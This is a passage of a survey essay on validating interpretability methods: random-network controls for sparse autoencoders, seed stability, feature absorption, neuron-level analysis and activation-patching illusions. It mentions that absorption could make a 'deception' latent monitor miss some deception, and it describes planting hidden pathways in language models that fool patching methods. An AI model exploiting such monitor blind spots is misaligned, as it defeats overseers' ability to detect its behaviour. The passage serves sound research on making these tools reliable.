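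The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 study, which examined the latents of a random one-layer model. Many latents responded to single tokens such as "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretation of them that made much sense.

This objection is largely right. If trained and random networks are equally likely to give a high score, the score is not evidence for or against the latents. Palade and Claude's artificial networks did not disprove the Golgi apparatus either. Both teams accept this. Heap and colleagues say their result does not imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call theirs a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

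But the objection doesn't make the average interpretability score good evidence for a set of latents, so anyone who relied on that score needs another reason to believe in them. The objection also implies that a better measurement should distinguish trained networks from random ones, which researchers can test.

Entropy did separate the trained networks from the random ones, but a latent that activates on many different tokens isn't necessarily meaningful. The latents from Heap and colleagues' noise control had the most consistently high entropy, and their descriptions were nearly useless. High entropy together with an accurate description is a better sign of meaning, and only the trained networks clearly had latents with both.

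Practical tasks can also separate trained encoders from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a random one that has 131,072 latents on matching tasks. The score is 1 if the correct match ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. On biomedical tasks, the trained encoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on average, and the random one did worse than using the activation vectors directly. The two encoders weren't perfectly matched. The random one had about the same average number of active latents but a very different distribution, and 11% of its latents never activated in the sample used to set it up. Even so, the result is good evidence that the learned latents contain something useful that random directions lack.

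Other tools can pass the random-network test more easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual numbers of the activation vector, without an autoencoder. When it repeated the search on random versions of three language models, it found none of 175 features in two and 11 in the third. It attributes those 11 to similarities between token embeddings that survived the random layers.

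### Dead salmons

Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for cases in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Their examples include Adebayo and colleagues' saliency maps and the autoencoders trained on random transformers.

The comparison with the salmon is useful but not exact. The salmon's apparent brain activity disappeared after a correction for the number of tests, but the latent for "papers" in a random network would remain, because the network's activations really do differ when that word appears. The latent becomes an artifact only if someone presents it as evidence of what the network learned to compute.

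Méloux and colleagues distinguish several ways an explanation can fail. One is estimation error, which includes failing to correct for multiple tests. Another is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, such as showing that a concept can be read from a network's activations and concluding that the network computes it. More data would help with estimation error, but not with the mismatch.

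They propose a simple test against random networks. The researchers analyse the trained network, repeat the analysis on B random versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random versions, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

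They applied the test to probes that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network, though the margin grew in the later layers. A random network also preserves information about words such as "awful", which are often enough to classify a review, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about opinions. A task that requires more than recognising individual words would be a better test of what the layers add.

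As a control, researchers can use a network with random weights, randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained network. These controls test different things, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to say which one they used and why.

### Choosing a fair random comparison

A control can also be too easy to beat. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. To test whether individual latents affected the network's answers, they subtracted each latent's contribution from the activations in turn, ran the rest of the network, and measured how much the output changed.

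They first compared this change with the effect of subtracting random directions. If the latents were no better than random directions, about 5% should have passed the test, but between 9% and 63% of ordinary latents passed. This is probably because much of the network's 128-dimensional activation space has little effect on its output, and a random direction lies mostly in that part of the space. Almost any direction based on real activations would have a larger effect, whether or not it corresponded to a feature.

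Neeraj and Sarkar therefore used stricter comparisons. They drew random directions that followed the spread of the real activations. They also trained autoencoders on activations from a network with random weights and on shuffled activations, in which each of the 128 numbers kept its usual range of values but came from a different particle than its neighbours.

The usual scores again did not separate the real network from the controls. The autoencoders explained 93.5 to 99.4% of the variance for the trained network and 96.3 to 99.4% for the random network. But in the last layer before the network combines its particles, 7.5% of the trained network's latents passed the stricter test of their effect on the output, compared with 0.37% for shuffled activations and 0.27% for random weights. Neeraj and Sarkar also tested whether latents followed quantities that physicists already use, such as the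 mass of a jet. 14.8% of the trained network's latents passed this test, compared with 4.1% for shuffled activations and 0.05% for random weights.

These large differences support the view that the near ties came from poor scores, but they don't show which latents to trust. With the first, weak comparison, 54 different latents passed every test, including a requirement to reappear in another training run. With the stricter comparison and a correction for the number of tests, none did. At the 5% level, such a correction allows for 5% of latents passing by luck, so if 7.5% pass, luck could account for two-thirds of them. The controls passed much less often than 5%, so the correction may have been stricter than necessary.

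A comparison can also be poor because it ignores how often latents are active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ranking Pythia's latents by how often they are active selected ones that were always on. The latents this ranking presented as most interpretable all had "the" as their top token. The paper therefore compares each latent with a control that is active about equally often.

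Neeraj and Sarkar got a clearer answer by testing latents in groups. They removed all the latents that tracked a jet's mass and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of similar strength. In every autoencoder they tested this way, the results supported the conclusion that the network uses jet mass to classify jets.

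## Whether separate runs and methods find the same features

After finding an interesting latent, a researcher can train a second sparse autoencoder to see whether the latent appears again, but often it does not. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can share fewer than half their latents. When a latent does reappear, the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both autoencoders were trained on the same activations.

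### Matching latents by direction

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one autoencoder need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers compare their directions instead, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the directions of two latents, u · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Some researchers match each latent with the most similar one in the other autoencoder, so several latents can have the same partner. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

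Two latents usually count as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Chance would almost never produce such a match. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a similarity of about 0.15.

However, this threshold can reject two latents that represent the same feature. Suppose each has a similarity of 0.8 to the feature, the level at which Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered. If the two latents differ from the feature in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so they do not match. A lower threshold would accept them, but it would also accept more pairs that represent related but different features.

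The size of the dictionary (the number of latents) also affects whether features match, because a larger autoencoder can split one latent into several. Suppose a small autoencoder has one latent for punctuation, and its direction is the average of the directions for different marks, which are equally long and at right angles to each other. If there are two marks and a larger autoencoder has a separate latent for each, both have a similarity of 0.71 to the general latent, which just passes the threshold. With three marks the similarity falls to 0.58, and with four to 0.50, so the researcher would find no match for the punctuation latent even though both autoencoders have latents for punctuation.

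### Runs that differ only in the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. These figures come from different models, but autoencoders with more latents also overlapped less within Pythia. Allowing more latents to be active at once also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

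When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched. Some latents therefore appear in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this more precisely with 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. The 75% is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and Gerasimov's team compared only decoder directions. A stricter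 threshold reduced the number of stable latents in every design the team tested, but did not change which designs were more stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a basic requirement, and that suitable designs and training can achieve it. Their main result is a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language model activations.

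This 0.80 is the average similarity of the matched pairs, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two can't be compared directly. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all the latents would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. But the average would also be 0.80 if a third of the pairs were identical and the rest were just under 0.7, and then only a third would count. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from the choice of score.

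The studies disagree about which designs are consistent. Song and colleagues made artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with at most three active at once. The directions a TopK autoencoder learned had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Enough data will determine the directions completely if an autoencoder uses the right number of active latents, it reconstructs the data perfectly, and no two sparse combinations of its directions give the same vector.

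Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders were less consistent on real activations than autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. In their most stable autoencoder with a penalty, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Song and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, and autoencoders do not reconstruct its activations perfectly. After training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents on GPT-2 were still unstable.

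### Dictionary size and feature absorption

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes. A canonical set of features would be complete, unique and impossible to break down further. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, the paper found that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary, so researchers who choose the number of latents partly choose which features they will find. Paulo and Belrose add that a further autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, can break latents down into more specific ones.

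Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is like looking at Mars through telescopes of different sizes, since marks that merge in one can separate in another. A larger telescope usually gives a more accurate picture, but a fault called feature absorption can prevent a larger dictionary from doing the same.

Absorption occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one that should also be active. Paulo and Belrose give an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024). An autoencoder may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general latent may not be.

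The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose the network represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for words starting with L and one for lions. Using a separate latent for each would incur a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of activation. A single latent of length 1 that points halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent for "lion", and the general latent comes to mean "starts with L, except for lion". TopK also favours the combined latent, because it uses only one of the limited number of latents allowed to be active.

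A short description of the general latent would probably leave out the exception. This could be serious if someone monitored a model with a general deception latent, because a more specific latent might fire in its place on one common kind of deception. Training again with a different seed might not reveal the problem, since the same loss could favor the same exception.

Absorption does not seem to be the main reason that runs disagree. Longer training generally increases absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed more when trained longer. They also found no absorption in their autoencoders, though they warn that the available test was not designed for the part of the network they studied.

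### What a second method can rule out

How much a second method adds depends on which errors it shares with the first autoencoder:

| Second method | What it still shares | What agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Network, text, activations, design and loss | An accident of the starting weights |
| Another autoencoder design | Network, text, activations and a preference for few active latents | A quirk of one design |
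| Another language model | Similar text and the same kind of autoencoder | A peculiarity of one network |
| Supervised probe | Network and activations | A product of the sparsity penalty |
| Intervention on behaviour | Network and the direction being tested | A pattern that the network does not use |

Agreement between seeds is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Running more seeds makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of the starting weights, but all the runs share the other possible errors, which limits how strong the evidence can become.

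Autoencoders trained separately may not have independent starting weights. Balagansky and colleagues reported matches between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

Agreement between seeds is still some evidence that a latent reflects what the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of latents was stable across seeds, and this held over a wide range of thresholds. Stability distinguished the trained network from the random one, which interpretability scores again could not do reliably.

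Trying a different autoencoder design can reveal a quirk of the original, but both designs may miss the same features. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, three designs found little beyond the most common features, so they could agree well and still all miss the same rare ones.

Agreement between language models is a stronger test, because the networks were trained separately. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found corresponding latents in models with different architectures. But if both models processed similar text, a latent for the word "papers" may appear in each simply because the word is in the text. Repeating the comparison with random networks would show how many of the matches come from the text alone.

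A supervised probe is useful because it learns from labelled examples and its training does not penalise active latents. Training a probe to recognise words starting with L would not reward it for leaving out "lion", so if a latent agreed with the probe on everything except a few words, absorption would be a likely explanation. But the probe still uses the same activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that probes can succeed on random networks too.

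A researcher can test whether the network uses the latent by intervening on its value and checking whether the model's answers change as the latent's description predicts. The prediction must be specific, and the effect must be larger than that of other directions of similar strength. Passing this test would, together with a probe that agrees with the latent, be much stronger evidence than results from another ten seeds.

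### Latents that appear only once

A latent that does not reappear may still be real. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted when the latent was active with a score of 0.865, where guessing would give 0.5. The latent's closest partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to a few characters embedded in longer words. This example is not typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose it for having a good description when its partner had a poor one. Latents that appeared in more runs generally had better descriptions, but a significant number that appeared in only one run also scored well.

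Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data give clearer evidence, because the true features are known. TopK recovered 43% of them and the other designs at most 9%, so each of the other autoencoders missed at least about four-fifths of the real features that TopK found. Keeping only the features that two designs agreed on would have discarded most of TopK's correct discoveries.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that real features can fail to reappear even when the design stays the same. They made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the eighty almost every time, but a latent for one of the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

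The autoencoders had found the plane but represented it with different directions. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, just as two surveyors can map the same field with grids at different angles. The GPT-2 latents showed a similar pattern. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove every unstable latent arises this way.

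Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from a reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for how rarely those are active. Removing the stable latents did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it used the reconstruction in place of its own activations. The unstable latents also tended to respond to simpler things. About 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings (parts of words), compared with 11% for the stable ones.

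Keeping only the features that reappear is therefore a sensible way to find a network's main features, but it is risky when looking for a rare one. It could remove the rare feature, as the engineers' averaging removed Deimos from the pictures of Mars.

### The return to individual neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. These neurons are units in each layer's MLP. When active, a neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and changes. Neurons are part of the network, so finding them doesn't require training an autoencoder, whose features can vary with the random seed. People still have to choose the text, describe what a neuron does and decide whether its activations have anything in common.

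Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread such examples. He now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a Newsroom America article (2026).

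Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that the neuron had one main function in roughly 90% of cases, often with small related ones. It had two related functions in about 7% of cases, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The two studies used models and methods too different to show how much neurons themselves have changed.

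The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". He counts this as one idea growing, but someone else might count two or three. He says the figure also changes with how many weak activations are included, and that readers should treat it as a rough guide. Chris Potts of Stanford University, an early critic, said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch.

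In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements from another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons, and another model was 95% accurate at using the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "American geography" would exclude most random text. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is stronger evidence because it would be difficult with a wrong description. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons really have several unrelated meanings.

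inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so following everything it does with one token would be much more work, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

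In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added "John" in both cases. An automated description based only on when the neuron was active didn't mention the name.

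The 1% and Cammarata's 90% describe different things. Shone and Dunlap measured how often a neuron's output mixes unrelated concepts, while Cammarata estimated how many neurons have one main job. The John neuron's output doesn't mix unrelated concepts, because it adds the same name each time, but someone judging its job by the passages that activate it could reasonably count two jobs.

### Whether neurons and latents agree

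Even if neurons are readable, latents may not be artifacts. Korznikov and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, where the outputs of many neurons add up. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream because it has more to store. She does not expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly and still need a tool such as an autoencoder for the residual stream.

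Cammarata contradicts one of the main reasons for building autoencoders, the belief that superposition had made neurons unreadable. If he is right, researchers studying neurons may not need an autoencoder, but that would not be evidence either way on whether a particular latent matches something the network uses.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that different methods agree in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoders do. They also used neurons to repeat a case study that other researchers had done with transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input, and got analogous results. This is better confirmation than repeating the training with a second seed, because a network's neurons don't depend on a sparsity penalty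 or a random starting dictionary.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained tools. The neurons they selected for a topic generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, probably because the classifiers combined information that no single neuron contains. Neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

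To test whether a latent and a neuron represent the same thing, researchers could choose a pair with matching descriptions in one model and switch off each in turn. If they do represent the same thing, the model should make similar mistakes both times, and far fewer of those mistakes when researchers switch off unrelated neurons or latents that are active about as often.

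## Circuits in neural networks that the test itself can create

Switching off a neuron or a latent helps show whether a network depends on it. Circuit researchers often instead copy a value from one run of the network into another, a method called activation patching. If the output changes, the copied value had an effect. But a patch can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the output may then change through a pathway the network does not normally use.

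### Activation patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain the method in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), using a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores the activations of one component, such as a layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

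This looks like stronger evidence than a probe can give. A probe can show that the activations contain the landmark's location, but the network may never use that information. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier study in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's answers. A probe might pick out such a neuron, but patching it would barely change the answers.

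After a patch, however, the network has to combine activations from two different sentences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that the copied value may be incompatible with its new context. If so, the change in output is real but reveals little about normal runs, much as the real folds in fixed bacteria revealed little about living bacteria.

### How a patch can use an idle path

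Because researchers usually treat features as directions, they often patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activations alone:

patched = b + (a · v − b · v) v

Here b is the activation vector in the run being changed, a is the vector from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1.

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a very small network. It takes a number x and has three hidden units, with h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. Its output is

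0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output therefore equals x and depends only on h3. The first unit varies with the input but affects nothing. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is always 0.

Suppose we run the network with x = −1 and patch in activations from a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. In those two units, the state is (−1, 0) in the run we are changing and (1, 0) in the other. The direction is (0.71, 0.71), so the two states lie at −0.71 and 0.71 along it. The difference, 1.41, times the direction is (1, 1), and the patched state is

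(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The third unit is still −1, so the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as if the input had been 1.

The combined patch along this direction uses the difference in h1 to switch on h2, which never happens in a normal run. Patching h1 alone would have no effect because the output does not depend on it, and patching h2 alone would have none because it is 0 in both runs. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

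### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. The model is given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and it should answer "Mary". Earlier research had traced a circuit for this task. Some attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) encode whether the repeated name was mentioned first or second, and later heads use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

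To look for the signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way. They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where anything above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name:

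| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP combines 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space do not affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions, and most of its effect vanished. Copying all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that the name-copying heads do not read, and the patch still worked.

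The MLP might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and patching one direction might separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there is poor evidence of a learned circuit.

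### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, objected to calling this an illusion. They pointed out that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later parts of a network ignore, so a genuine direction can lie partly in those dimensions.

Wu and colleagues used the example of h3, the unit that really carries the signal in the small network. Only the part of a direction that lies along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), can affect the output, and for h3 this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from x = 5 into x = 1 along this part alone, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction lost 80% of its effect and seemed to fail the test.

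That result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. The patching formula uses directions of length 1, and if we rescale the remaining part to that length, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also keeps its full effect if we treat it the same way, because in a network with a single output, only one direction can change that output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this check cannot identify the genuine direction in the small network, though it was more useful in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

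Wu and colleagues also argued that the MLP result was too weak to need explaining. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much effect would change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. The teams therefore agree about where the signal is easy to find and disagree mainly about what the small effect in the MLP means.

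Wu and colleagues' best objection is to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could pass by learning to produce that one answer. The objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

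### Planting hidden paths in language models

In most networks, nobody knows which successful patches work for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) introduced the term "hidden pathways" for parts that are inactive in normal runs but affect the output after an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models gave the same answers as before. After each patch, Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off and see whether the patch still worked.

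DAS often found the planted pathways. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successful patches on this task got more than half their effect from those pathways. The figure was at most about 7% on a task about singular and plural verbs, where GPT-2 has a stronger signal of its own. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 47 to 76% even on the verb task.

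On the pronoun task, measuring how far the patched activations were from normal ones did worse than guessing at identifying patches that worked through a planted path, perhaps because a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to activate the path. Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They limited each neuron there to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. Their score is the probability that the check ranks a patch that depends on a planted path above a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted paths pushed neurons outside their normal range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when the paths produced unusual combinations of normal values.

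In models without planted paths, this check flagged at most 0.8% of the successful patches made by standard methods. This suggests that few of those patches depended on out-of-range hidden paths, because the check flagged 80 to 94% of the patches that depended on planted paths of that kind. The patches could still have depended on in-range hidden paths, because the check flagged at most 2.6% of the patches that depended on planted in-range paths.

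The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using either the direction it had already found or the main direction of variation, DAS still produced 154 successful patches on the verb task, and the check flagged 49 of them. Liu and Chen call the flagged patches "candidates" because nobody knows the correct mechanism in the unmodified model.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

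Even if a patch does not create a new path, more than one explanation may pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. A network could test whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, or it could detect the input pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately.

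The researchers tested every circuit in the network by removing everything else and running what remained. Eighty-five circuits gave perfect answers. When the researchers interpreted each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms and used patches to test where in the network each might be. This produced 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

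XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from any added noise, so a circuit can pass the test fairly easily. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that a network with less spare capacity allows fewer interpretations.

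A full search is impossible in a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS normally relies on a linear map, which amounts to choosing new axes for the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm for the task it performs. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can be set to produce any answer, and that the network solves the task.

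Roughly, the proof works because the activations contain enough information to identify the input. A flexible map can use this information to construct patched activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on networks that could not do the task. On more than 80% of patches, a small network with random weights matched an algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs. On the task with Mary and John, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million random weights reached 100%. Linear maps, by contrast, approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress at the task.

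The flexible maps had passed on new test sentences, but those sentences used names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested them on entirely different names, the maps failed. Testing on new sentences is therefore not enough if a map can rely on familiar names.

### Comparing a circuit with other circuits

Automated methods now search for circuits by choosing connections between a model's components. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour it can restore:

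faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term in the faithfulness formula measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer over a wrong one. The clean value comes from the original sentence, the corrupted value from an altered sentence, and the patched value from the altered sentence with the circuit's activations copied from the original. If these values are 4, −2 and 3.1, faithfulness is (3.1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 5.1/6, or 0.85. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, accepted the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 in each of four models, the largest of which has 4 billion weights.

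Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows how much of such a score comes from size alone. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for studying circuits, includes this comparison and a comparison with the connections that have the largest weights. It calculates how many standard deviations the circuit's score is above the random circuits' average.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for a copying task. After reading a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model should produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that ranged from rare to common.

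The circuits for rare and common tokens looked like separate mechanisms, but circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in the circuits for most kinds of token alone recovered at least 99% of the performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. A comparison with random circuits can show that a circuit is useful, but not that it is the only useful one.

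Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained six small networks that used different components to copy from the prompt and to answer from memory, and their method found different circuits that did different things.

They also found a problem with a common way of running a circuit, which keeps every outgoing connection from a chosen component even if the search selected only one. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so much of a circuit's apparent success can come from connections outside it.

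### Different ablations and built-in circuits

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to replace the activations outside it. They can use activations from another prompt (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zero. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods by making altered versions of known circuits without changing their size. It ranked the circuits by how closely their outputs matched the full model's, then tested them on 100 new prompts.

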